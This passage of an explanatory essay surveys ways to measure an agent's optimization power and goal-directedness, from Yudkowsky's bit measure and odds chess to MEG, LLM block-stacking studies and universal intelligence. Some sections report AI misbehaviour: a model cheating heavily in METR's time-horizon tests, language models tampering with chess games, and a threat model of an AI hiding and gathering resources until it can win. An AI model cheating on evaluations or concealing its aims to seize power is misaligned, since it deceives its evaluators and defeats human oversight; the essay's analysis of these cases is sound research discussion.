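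He cautioned that we can't infer from his games how large the advantage would have to be in the real world. The real world has secrets, new technologies, alliances and betrayals, most of which help the more intelligent side. Moves also don't alternate, so a fast thinker can act many times before a slow one responds. A chess engine has to start the game with whatever pieces it gets, while an AI in a weak position could cooperate, hide and gather resources until it expected to win.

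Commenters disagreed about whether skill matters more in larger domains. One argued that there is little room for skill in noughts and crosses, more in chess and far more in the world. Another replied that the world is also much less predictable. Someone far more intelligent than a meteorologist would still struggle to predict the weather on a particular day next year, so intelligence may help only on average over a long time and might not decide a single contest.

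Odds chess supports titotal's general point that a large enough advantage beats superior skill. But even in chess, an engine trained for odds games soon showed that the first estimate of how large the advantage must be was wrong, so there is little reason to trust a figure from chess in the real world.

### Ranking agents by who prevails

One proposal compares agents without a baseline. If two agents with incompatible goals are in the same world and the first agent's goal reliably comes about, the first agent counts as more powerful. The proposer suspected that each agent could then have a single score, and that an agent with a much higher score would reliably win. In a complicated enough world, winning would also require ability in many domains.

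The ranking is only consistent if there are no cycles. One objection is that A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, as can happen when three species prey on one another. Yudkowsky gives a similar case in *Optimization*, where three versions of a gene can displace one another in a circle. He concludes that we can't interpret such a system as optimizing while it is cycling. The cycle would not show up in a rating system. If each of three agents beats the next 75% of the time, all three get the same Elo rating, which implies that every match is even.

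Even between two agents, the winner can depend on the conditions. With the same extra knight, Liang scored 20% against Leela in the fastest games and 62.5% in the longer ones. The objector suggested testing agents in a standard set of environments. This would give each agent a definite score, but someone would have to choose the environments, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

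In a conflict, the agent with the easier goal also has an advantage. If a toddler wants a vase broken and a curator wants it whole, the vase may well end up broken, but this hardly makes the toddler the more powerful optimizer. Measuring each result against a baseline corrects for this by accounting for how much easier it is to break a vase than to keep it whole. The proposer accepted as a further limitation that many tasks requiring intelligence involve no opponent.

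### The argument about AI risk

Yudkowsky wrote in *Optimization* that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is both necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. Laid out as an argument that advanced AI is dangerous, his position has four premises:

1. An AI can do great harm or good only if it can steer the future toward outcomes it prefers.
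2. If it can do this well enough, it doesn't matter whether anyone calls it intelligent.
3. Powerful optimizers don't all prefer what people prefer.
4. An AI that is good enough at solving problems will be able to steer the future.

The post states the first three but not the fourth, which we need to conclude that clever machines are dangerous.

The first premise seems too strong, because a starting advantage can replace optimization. A random number generator connected to a missile launcher has no preferences and doesn't steer toward any outcome, yet it could kill millions of people. The premise is more plausible when an AI has to overcome resistance to cause harm.

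Yudkowsky supports the second premise with the example of an AI that people dismiss as merely mechanical. If its outputs break into computer networks, build molecular machines and wipe out humanity, those people die whether or not they were right about how it works. The example is convincing, and it is a good reason to have a measure that ignores how an agent gets its results. The third premise is only that some possible minds would steer toward bad outcomes, which leaves open how likely we are to build one.

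Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence means achieving goals across many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. He says that Stalin's power, like Donald Trump's, depended on authority and on getting many people to cooperate, and that physicists don't run the world. Patel grants that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives. But companies currently make AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doesn't think ability at these tasks correlates strongly with power.

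Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink the world.

A commenter answered that this overlooks how easily AI systems can be copied. Among humans, scientific understanding and political influence usually belong to different people, who have to find ways to work together. An AI could in principle have both, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals. The commenter thought the copies would eventually gain more and more control over the physical world if people gave them the opportunity.

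Patel's argument weakens the fourth premise but leaves the second intact. Optimization power measures results regardless of how an agent gets them, so authority and trust raise a score as much as cleverness does. Stalin should score very highly on a measure of who can change the world. A large group of automated firms could also be a powerful optimization process, even if no single system in it was. But we can't infer this kind of power from a high score at coding or chess, where a system can succeed without anyone's permission.

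### Equal power for different goals

An AI that people control could still do harm if it is much better at serving some of their goals than others. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposes a test for this in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020). Suppose an AI does whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asks. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably also wants the world to be in a good state. If the AI is much better at making money, he might give it a great deal of influence for that purpose, or competitors with similar systems might force him to. Either way, his other values would have less effect on what happens.

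The name comes from an idea that Paul Christiano discussed in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, people could use a similar one to gain influence for their own values. It fails if the AI systems that people rely on are good at pursuing only certain kinds of goals.

Hubinger first defines optimization power for a whole system, using a *quantilizer*. This is an imaginary agent that ranks the possible actions and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the baseline. To score a system $M$ on a goal $U$, we find the smallest fraction $q^*$ at which $M$ still does at least as well as the quantilizer on average:

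$$\mathrm{OP}_U(M) = -\log_2 q^*$$

A system that does as well as a random pick from the best eighth scores 3 bits. One that acts at random matches a quantilizer that uses the whole range, so it scores 0 rather than averaging 1.44. A single lucky result doesn't help, because the comparison uses expected results. (Hubinger's text puts the comparison the other way round, but a quantilizer improves as $q$ shrinks, so that wording would allow unlimited scores.)

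The test is whether a training method produces systems with similar scores for all the goals we might want to give them. Hubinger measures this by the standard deviation of the scores. If the method produces one system with 30 bits for making money and another with 10 bits for improving the world, the standard deviation is 10. If both get 20 bits, it is 0. Goals that are hard for everyone don't automatically count against the method, because the baseline also does worse on them.

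Hubinger suggests a baseline that favours simple policies, like the random programs discussed earlier. A commenter pointed out that this baseline can create score differences unrelated to competence. A program that pursues a complicated goal well usually has to contain a description of that goal, so such programs are rarer and score higher. If one goal takes 50 bits to describe and another takes 500, the difference in length alone could produce a score gap of up to 450 bits. Hubinger agreed that the scores need correcting for description length.

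The test also fails when many policies do equally well. If the best thousandth of policies all achieve the highest possible result, a system among them also matches every stricter quantilizer, so its score has no limit. Hubinger therefore restricts the test to goals for which a stricter selection always gives a better result. We also need to know the average score, not just the spread, because a method whose systems score 2 bits on every goal has a standard deviation of 0.

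## Which goal the agent is scored on

Hubinger's test assumes that we know each system's goal because we gave it one, but often we have to guess. A stranger who leaves the market stall with the lightest of the sixteen melons scores 0 bits if she wanted a heavy melon and 4 bits if she wanted one that was easy to carry, even though her behaviour is the same in both cases.

We can also give any agent the highest possible score by inventing a goal that matches what happened. If the stranger wanted exactly that melon, in her left hand, at that minute, then no other outcome would have been as good, and her score is perfect. A landslide would also score perfectly if we said its goal was to put every stone where it landed. The web page *Defining optimization* points out that one can treat any system this way, by claiming that it was optimizing for exactly what happened.

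In a comment on *Optimization*, Hanson wrote that unless we narrow down the possible preferences in advance, we might explain any behaviour as optimizing something, though he noticed that this causes little trouble in practice. Another commenter suggested that this is because most things we call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, and members of one class, such as humans, tend to want similar things. A third warned that we can't rely on this familiarity when the optimizer is an alien or an AI, so we would have to justify any limits we set on what it might want.

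### Goals that shorten the description

Yudkowsky credits a system with a goal only if stating the goal, and how powerful the system is, shortens the total description of what we observe. He gave the same answer for the random-looking string of coin flips. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he mentions the hypothesis that a lottery "wanted" the numbers it drew one day in October 2008. If the lottery draws six numbers from 49, the result scores 23.7 bits on this goal, but stating the goal takes just as many bits and doesn't help predict the next draw.

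A coin that always lands heads is a harder case. Listing 1,000 flips of an ordinary coin takes 1,000 bits. If it takes 20 bits to say "this coin wants to land heads and always succeeds", the goal saves 980 bits, so the coin meets the first condition. But "this coin always lands heads" is shorter and predicts the flips just as well. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky therefore also requires that there be no better description that avoids talking about optimization.

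Deep Blue meets both conditions for a human observer. Suppose a player who moves at random would beat a certain opponent one game in a million, and Deep Blue beats that opponent ten times. Describing the ten wins takes 199 bits if we assume random play. Now suppose it takes 100 bits to explain what winning at chess means and that Deep Blue wins 95% of the time. Each win then adds only 0.07 bits, for a total of about 101. Stating the goal doesn't shorten the description until the sixth win, because the first five take slightly less than 100 bits to describe under random play.

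Knowing an agent's goal also lets us predict the result without predicting the moves. A strong player might narrow each of Deep Blue's moves down to five equally likely candidates. That leaves 2.3 bits of uncertainty per move, or 93 bits over a 40-move game, compared with about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about whether Deep Blue will win. By contrast, Yudkowsky points out that we normally can't predict where billiard balls will stop without working out what happens along the way.

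Whether a goal is useful therefore depends on who is making the prediction. A mind that could run Deep Blue's program in its head would know every move in advance and wouldn't need the goal. Yudkowsky accepts this and adds that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict humans without attributing goals to them, by modelling our brains as machinery.

We can sometimes score a system without knowing its final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery with flexible superconducting cables that carry large currents at high temperatures. We could tell that the cables are a remarkably good way to move electricity, and score the design on that smaller goal, without knowing what the aliens use the electricity for.

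Behaviour can mislead us about what a system wants. One commenter on *Optimization* found it hard to tell whether an agent wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. Another imagined a jailer who offers a prisoner food, water or a good book every few hours. Someone who has just eaten has less reason to choose food again, so the prisoner's choices may look inconsistent when they are not.

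### Disturbing the system

Alex Flint proposes a more physical test in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably toward a small set of target states from any of a much broader set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. He applies this definition to the whole system, including whatever the agent acts on, so we don't have to decide where the agent ends.

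This test rules out many trivial goals. If we jog the lottery machine, it draws different numbers. If we kick one stone during the landslide, the others land in different places. If Deep Blue's opponent tries a different opening, Deep Blue plays different moves but still usually wins, which is evidence that its goal is to win rather than to play exactly this game.

However, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point also passes. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization". Most attempts at a definition include them, but people are usually interested in results that seem surprising or impressive. Yudkowsky's second condition excludes the ball, since we can predict its behaviour from "balls roll downhill" without mentioning a goal.

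Flint's definition requires the target to be small but doesn't give a score. We could calculate one by comparing the size of the target with the size of the region around it. If a system reliably moves from any of 1,024 equally likely states to a single one, it scores 10 bits.

### Being able and trying

Even when we know which goal we want to test, the agent may not be pursuing it. A grandmaster who lets a child win scores 0 bits on the goal of winning, though she could have won easily. Researchers who test language models distinguish capability from propensity. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes capability as what models can do and propensity as what they tend to choose.

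*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses a question about risk to show how easily we could mistake a model's preferences for a lack of ability. The question is whether you would prefer \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30, or a 1% chance of \$500. The average winnings are \$10, \$15 and \$5. If we score the answer by average winnings, a model that takes the certain \$10 gets 0.58 bits instead of the maximum 1.58. But the model may be able to calculate the averages and still choose the \$10 because it dislikes risk. The paper finds that differences in such tendencies lead to predictable differences in performance between models with similar capabilities.

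A low score on an assigned goal is weak evidence of low ability unless we know the agent was trying to achieve it. A consistently high score is better evidence of ability, after we account for luck and starting advantages.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on the idea that a goal should help us predict behaviour. In the paper's main example, a mouse can see whether a piece of cheese is on its left or right, and moves toward it 80% of the time.

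To test whether the mouse is pursuing the cheese, they construct a range of imaginary mice that pursue it with different levels of competence and otherwise behave as randomly as possible. An imaginary mouse in situation $s$ chooses action $d$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u(d,s)}$, where $u$ is the expected utility of the action. At $\beta = 0$ the mouse moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. They then find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one, and compare its predictions with random guessing. For a single decision with $n$ possible actions, the formula is

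$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the real mouse's policy and $\pi_\beta$ is the imaginary one. The best match is an imaginary mouse that also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of its predicted probabilities is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese gets 0.69 nats, which is exactly 1 bit.

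With random movement as the baseline, getting the cheese is worth 1 bit of optimization power. The mouse that always gets it scores 1 bit on both optimization power and MEG. But the mouse that gets it 80% of the time averages 0.8 bits of optimization power, and a mouse that moves at random averages 0.5 bits although its MEG is zero. The measures differ most for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, which has 0 bits of optimization power but a MEG of 1 bit, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

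Like optimization power, MEG gives higher scores for reaching smaller targets. In a grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square to four, and MEG fell for agents that pursued the goal optimally. When more policies do well, success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. But MEG stayed high when the researchers searched for the goal that best fitted the agents' behaviour. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching only those squares predicted their behaviour better than their actual goal did.

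The trivial goal is a problem for MEG too. If any goal is allowed, every deterministic policy is maximally directed toward its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how directed a language model is toward the text it outputs would tell us little. They avoid this by considering only goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up. They note that one could instead penalize complicated goals, which is close to Yudkowsky's solution. However, MEG may be misleadingly low if the evaluator leaves out what the system is really pursuing.

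"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. This helps an evaluator who can't watch for long, but it also means MEG may not show which of the two the agent ultimately cares about.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and one could also ask whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. One can always add another detail to a goal, and the same behaviour may fit the goal with or without it. In their view, a measure like MEG shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

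They are right about this, but it seems less damaging than it sounds. We can answer many of these questions by disturbing the system, for example by replacing the cheese with a different piece or with olives. An evaluator can't test every detail, but usually needs to distinguish only a few goals.

Another of their examples, a maze with no cheese, is more troublesome. Every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so we can't distinguish a hungry mouse from one wandering at random. MEG also can't distinguish a half-hearted mouse from an eager one with poor eyesight.

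### Comparing language models with their own skills

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They test a model's relevant skills one at a time, estimate how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compare this with how well it actually does:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

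Here $R$ is the model's actual result, $R_0$ is the result of random actions, and $R_c$ is the best result its skills would allow. A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that makes full use of its skills scores 1. This is like the share of the possible gain discussed earlier, except that the maximum is the best this model could achieve.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, which are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Two blocks chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 centimetres, and the two tallest average 17.5. If a model's skills would allow an average of 17.2 but its towers average 16.6, it gains 1.6 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 2.2, so its goal-directedness is 1.6/2.2, or 0.73. A less skilled model that can average only 16.4, and reaches that average, scores 1 even though its towers are shorter.

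Everitt and colleagues used four tasks with blocks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks with a noisy instrument and stack the two tallest | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing the possible divisions, evaluating them, choosing the best |
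| Plan and Execute | Choose and build the two towers despite random errors and distracting text | The same three skills, and building a specified pair of towers |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All five skills |

They tested eight models in March and April 2025: three from Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 1.5), three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku). For each task and skill test, they used 30 random seeds, with three, four or five blocks. They then ran 10,000 simulations per setting to estimate how well each model could perform given its skills. For the first task, a simulation takes the true heights, adds errors drawn from the model's own height estimates, and stacks the two blocks that then appear tallest.

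Most of the models did not make full use of their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the margins were too small to be certain. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just about one task.

The models fell short most clearly in measuring the blocks. A single reading is typically off by about 10% of a block's height, and averaging nine readings would reduce the error to about 3%. Every model took fewer readings per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, went ahead without them and built a poor pair of towers.

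Goal-directedness also differed from performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose which towers to build. Their goal-directedness was lower because they had more skill that they could have used. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness on the same task, though they didn't do it perfectly.

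Conversation length can't fully explain why the models do worse on larger tasks than their skills would allow. Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do all the steps of a larger task in one conversation, but prompted them separately for each step. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat on Information Gathering, but it still did much worse than its skills would allow.

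The results support the distinction between ability and effort, but they don't show that the models lacked motivation in general. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may also train models to give short answers and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead. The method also assumes that a short skill test requires less goal-directedness than a longer task. Everitt and colleagues find this plausible and argue that their results support it, but allow that the larger task might sometimes motivate a model more. All eight models are now old, and when Everitt and colleagues tried models that reason at length before answering, these often made up the environment's replies. We therefore can't assume that current models have the same shortfall.

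### Looking inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine several of these approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a grid, which it could see in full as text. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence that the model was pursuing the goal square and not just following habits that suited certain layouts.

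Other changes showed that keys influenced the model even when they were useless. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% on matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instructions.

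They also examined whether the model's mistakes made sense given its internal map of the grid. To reconstruct that map, they trained a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. A score based only on behaviour would count these moves against the model's goal-directedness, although the model may have been heading for the goal as best it could.

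This evidence is only suggestive. The probe identified only about 70% of the squares correctly, and with four possible moves, some wrong moves would match the map by chance. Changing the activity in a single layer also had no clear effect on the model's behaviour, so Arghal and colleagues couldn't show that the map caused the moves.

### Cheating and creative shortcuts

An agent may also do what the test rewards without doing what the evaluator wanted. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, encountered this in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to R&D World, METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated. METR (2026) published three estimates, each with a different way of counting attempts that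 involved cheating.

| How cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, because METR discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

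The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though the model behaved the same way in all three cases. The first rule ranks an honest solution above a cheating one, while the third treats them as equally good. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids this choice, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

We can't tell from any of the rules whether a model that cheated could have done the work honestly. If we read the estimates as measures of honest ability, counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. METR could test this with a disturbance like Flint's, by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. If the model then did the work, we would know that it had been able to do it the first time.

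Language models have also won chess games by tampering with the game. Yudkowsky wanted a definition of intelligence to count such shortcuts, like snatching the opponent's queen off the board, but an evaluator measuring how well a model plays chess has to exclude them.

Suppose a player who chooses legal moves at random beats a certain engine one time in a billion. If only fair wins count, a model that wins by tampering scores 0 bits. If any recorded win counts and the baseline is still random legal moves, the same model scores 29.9 bits. But if the model can tamper with the game, the baseline should be able to as well. If one in a thousand random sequences of actions would alter the game in the player's favour, the score falls to about 10 bits. A fair win also scores only about 10 bits when any recorded win counts, because tampering is a much easier way to get one.

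Yudkowsky's wish and METR's standard rule are compatible because they suit different questions. Someone deciding whether to trust GPT-5.6 Sol with a software project needs to know how often it does the work as intended, and should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know what the model could achieve when nobody enforces the rules should count its shortcuts as successes, and not treat 11.3 hours as a limit on its ability.

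## Scores that cover many domains

Once we have settled an agent's goal and decided which shortcuts to allow, we can score the agent in one domain. But people usually want a single score across many domains. They ask whether one AI model is more capable than another, or whether AI has overtaken humans, as though each had one general level of ability.

Adding up the bits from every domain is the simplest way to get a score that covers them all, but the total is a poor measure of general ability because domains have different ceilings. If noughts and crosses has a ceiling of 3 bits and a long strategy game has a ceiling of 130, the strategy game can add far more to the total.

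| | Noughts and crosses (bits) | Strategy game (bits) | Sum (bits) | Average share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 3 | 100 | 103 | 88% |
| Second agent | 0 | 110 | 110 | 42% |

The second agent has the higher sum although it can't play noughts and crosses at all. If we divide each score by its ceiling before averaging, the first agent has a much higher average. But one bit at noughts and crosses then counts as much as 43 bits at the strategy game, and it isn't obvious why it should. The result also depends on which domains we include. Ord's string of zeros, at 9,999,999 bits, would outweigh both games in a sum, and including ten variants of the strategy game would favour whoever is good at it. Combining the scores into a single figure requires weights, which the formula for optimization power doesn't supply.

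A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* recalled a suggestion to test agents on narrow goals across a "canonical set of environments". Somebody would have to choose the set. Ord, commenting on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, presumed that Yudkowsky couldn't mean to include every possible problem and count them all equally, because of the no-free-lunch theorems.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

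These theorems concern search algorithms that evaluate options one at a time and never repeat one. If every way of assigning values to the options is equally likely, all such algorithms do equally well on average.

Suppose the sixteen melons lie in a row and every order is equally likely. A shopper lifts four and takes the heaviest. She averages 2.58 bits whether she starts from the left, starts from the right, or uses the weights so far to choose the next melon, because she can't learn where the heavier ones are from the melons she has lifted. Starting from the left works better if the seller puts the heavy melons on the left, and worse if they are on the right.

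If we averaged optimization power over all possible problems, every searcher with the same number of tries would get the same score, even those that seem perverse. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two algorithms that look for low ground, one by walking downhill and the other by walking uphill. Over all possible landscapes, the total amount by which the downhill algorithm wins equals the total amount by which it loses.

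Wolpert's main point is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems it meets. He uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool and doesn't claim that real problems follow it, so the theorems don't imply that all algorithms are equally good in practice. He also warns that we can't choose an algorithm just from knowing that real problems aren't uniformly distributed.

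Equal performance also requires rather special conditions. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that all algorithms tie on a finite set of problems if and only if the problems are equally likely and shuffling the values among the options always gives another problem in the set. They think practical classes of problems are unlikely to meet the second condition. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorems fail for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

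The theorems therefore rule out a general score that favours no kind of problem over any other. We can still compare agents across many domains if we say how much each domain counts.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter proposed a set of weights in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

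$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment $\mu$ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect reward, so an environment can represent a chess game, a maze or almost any other task by rewarding success at it. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$.

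The remaining term, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, is the weight. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. IQ tests also reward this, since the expected next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 10, although a longer formula also fits the sequence and gives 58.

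Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game and a maze.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Agent A scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or 0.119. Agent B scores 0.5/8 + 1.0/32, or 0.094. B has the higher average reward, 0.75 against 0.55, but A ranks higher because it is better at the simpler task.

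This score depends on how much reward an agent gets, whereas optimization power depends on how rare such a result is. The score also has no baseline, so an agent that acts at random still gets some credit from environments that give reward whatever it does. Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is only one fairly complex environment among many. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward would score higher. They are less sure how people would score, because human brains are specialized for human senses. They also leave efficiency out of the definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

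Nobody can compute universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this because they propose it as a definition rather than a test.

The choice of *reference machine*, the universal computer on which we measure program length, is a more serious problem. If the guessing game takes 5 bits on another machine and the maze takes 3, A's score falls to 0.053 and B's rises to 0.141, so their ranking reverses. Changing the machine changes each weight by at most a fixed factor, but that factor can be as large as $2^{200}$ if the program that translates between the machines is 200 bits long.

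Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's score. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the test. They built a test that puts nearly all the weight on one environment, where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI scores almost nothing on this test. They also showed that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it a score as close to the highest possible as we like.

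They call such machines unnatural, and it would be odd to choose one for a real test. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. We could require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard.

Weighting by simplicity may also help less than hoped. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) studies search problems weighted in a similar way and finds that some algorithms have an advantage, but no computable algorithm can do much better than random search.

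### Testing agents on random programs

Legg later helped turn the definition into a test that computers can run. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generate programs at random, use each as an environment, and average the rewards an agent collects to get its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Simple environments count for more because each extra random bit halves a program's chance of being drawn.

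They adapted BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as their reference machine. Each program could run for 1,000 steps per turn and give a reward between −100 and +100. They discarded programs that ran too long, so they didn't need to know whether a program would ever finish. The first bit of each program determined whether the signs of all its rewards were reversed. An agent that acts at random therefore scores zero on average, which gives the test a baseline that the original definition lacked.

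Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples for most of their agents. With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents ranked as expected. Random actions scored lowest, followed by an agent that only tracked each action's average reward, then three increasingly sophisticated learning programs. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest. It did relatively worse with fewer turns because it took longer to learn. More search consistently raised its score.

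The ranking held up when they changed details such as the number of symbols on the machine's tape, but they tried only one basic reference machine and acknowledge that others need testing. The ranking's agreement with expectations is also weak evidence for the test, because the people who designed it share those expectations.

Legg and Veness describe a related experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, who tested people and a simple learning program in small environments with random transitions between three, six or nine states. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. A test that avoids favouring human skills may therefore favour other skills, as we would expect from Wolpert's argument.

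### Goal-directed intelligence

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* suggested scoring an agent on every possible goal and keeping the highest score. The commenter also pointed out that this method would treat every agent as having the goal that the laws of physics hold, and as achieving it perfectly.

Vanessa Kosoy's *goal-directed intelligence* also looks for the goal that suits an agent best, but it charges for the length of the explanation. Let $U$ be a utility function and $\zeta$ a set of beliefs about what the world is like. Her definition amounts to finding the largest possible value of

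$$g = \min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta)$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over all policies that achieve $U$ at least as well as the agent does, given the beliefs $\zeta$. The first term is the length of the shortest program that does as well. From this we subtract the length of the goal, and then a penalty for beliefs that differ from a standard prior $\zeta_0$, which favours simple worlds. If no program shorter than 500 bits does as well as the agent, the goal takes 100 bits to state and the beliefs cost 50, then $g$ is 350 bits.

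Both kinds of trivial goal now get low scores. If the goal is that the laws of physics hold, any program achieves it, however short, so the first term is tiny. If the goal is to do exactly what the agent did, describing the goal takes about as many bits as describing the agent's policy, so the score is close to zero.

Kosoy says that Yudkowsky's measure with a universal prior is essentially the computationally unbounded version of hers, once we fix the goal and the beliefs. To see why, suppose we score a policy against random programs. A program of length $K$ has probability $2^{-K}$, so if the shortest program that does as well as the policy contributes most of the total probability, the policy's optimization power is roughly that program's length, which is 500 bits in the example. Kosoy's score is 150 bits lower, and this difference is the same for every policy we compare on that goal and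 those beliefs.

Changing the reference machine can make any policy score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it can change Kosoy's score by only a constant number of bits. This is an advantage, though the constant may be hundreds of bits, enough to cancel the 350 in the example. The unbounded version of Kosoy's score is also uncomputable. And because the score uses the goal that suits an agent best, it doesn't measure how well the agent would pursue other goals.

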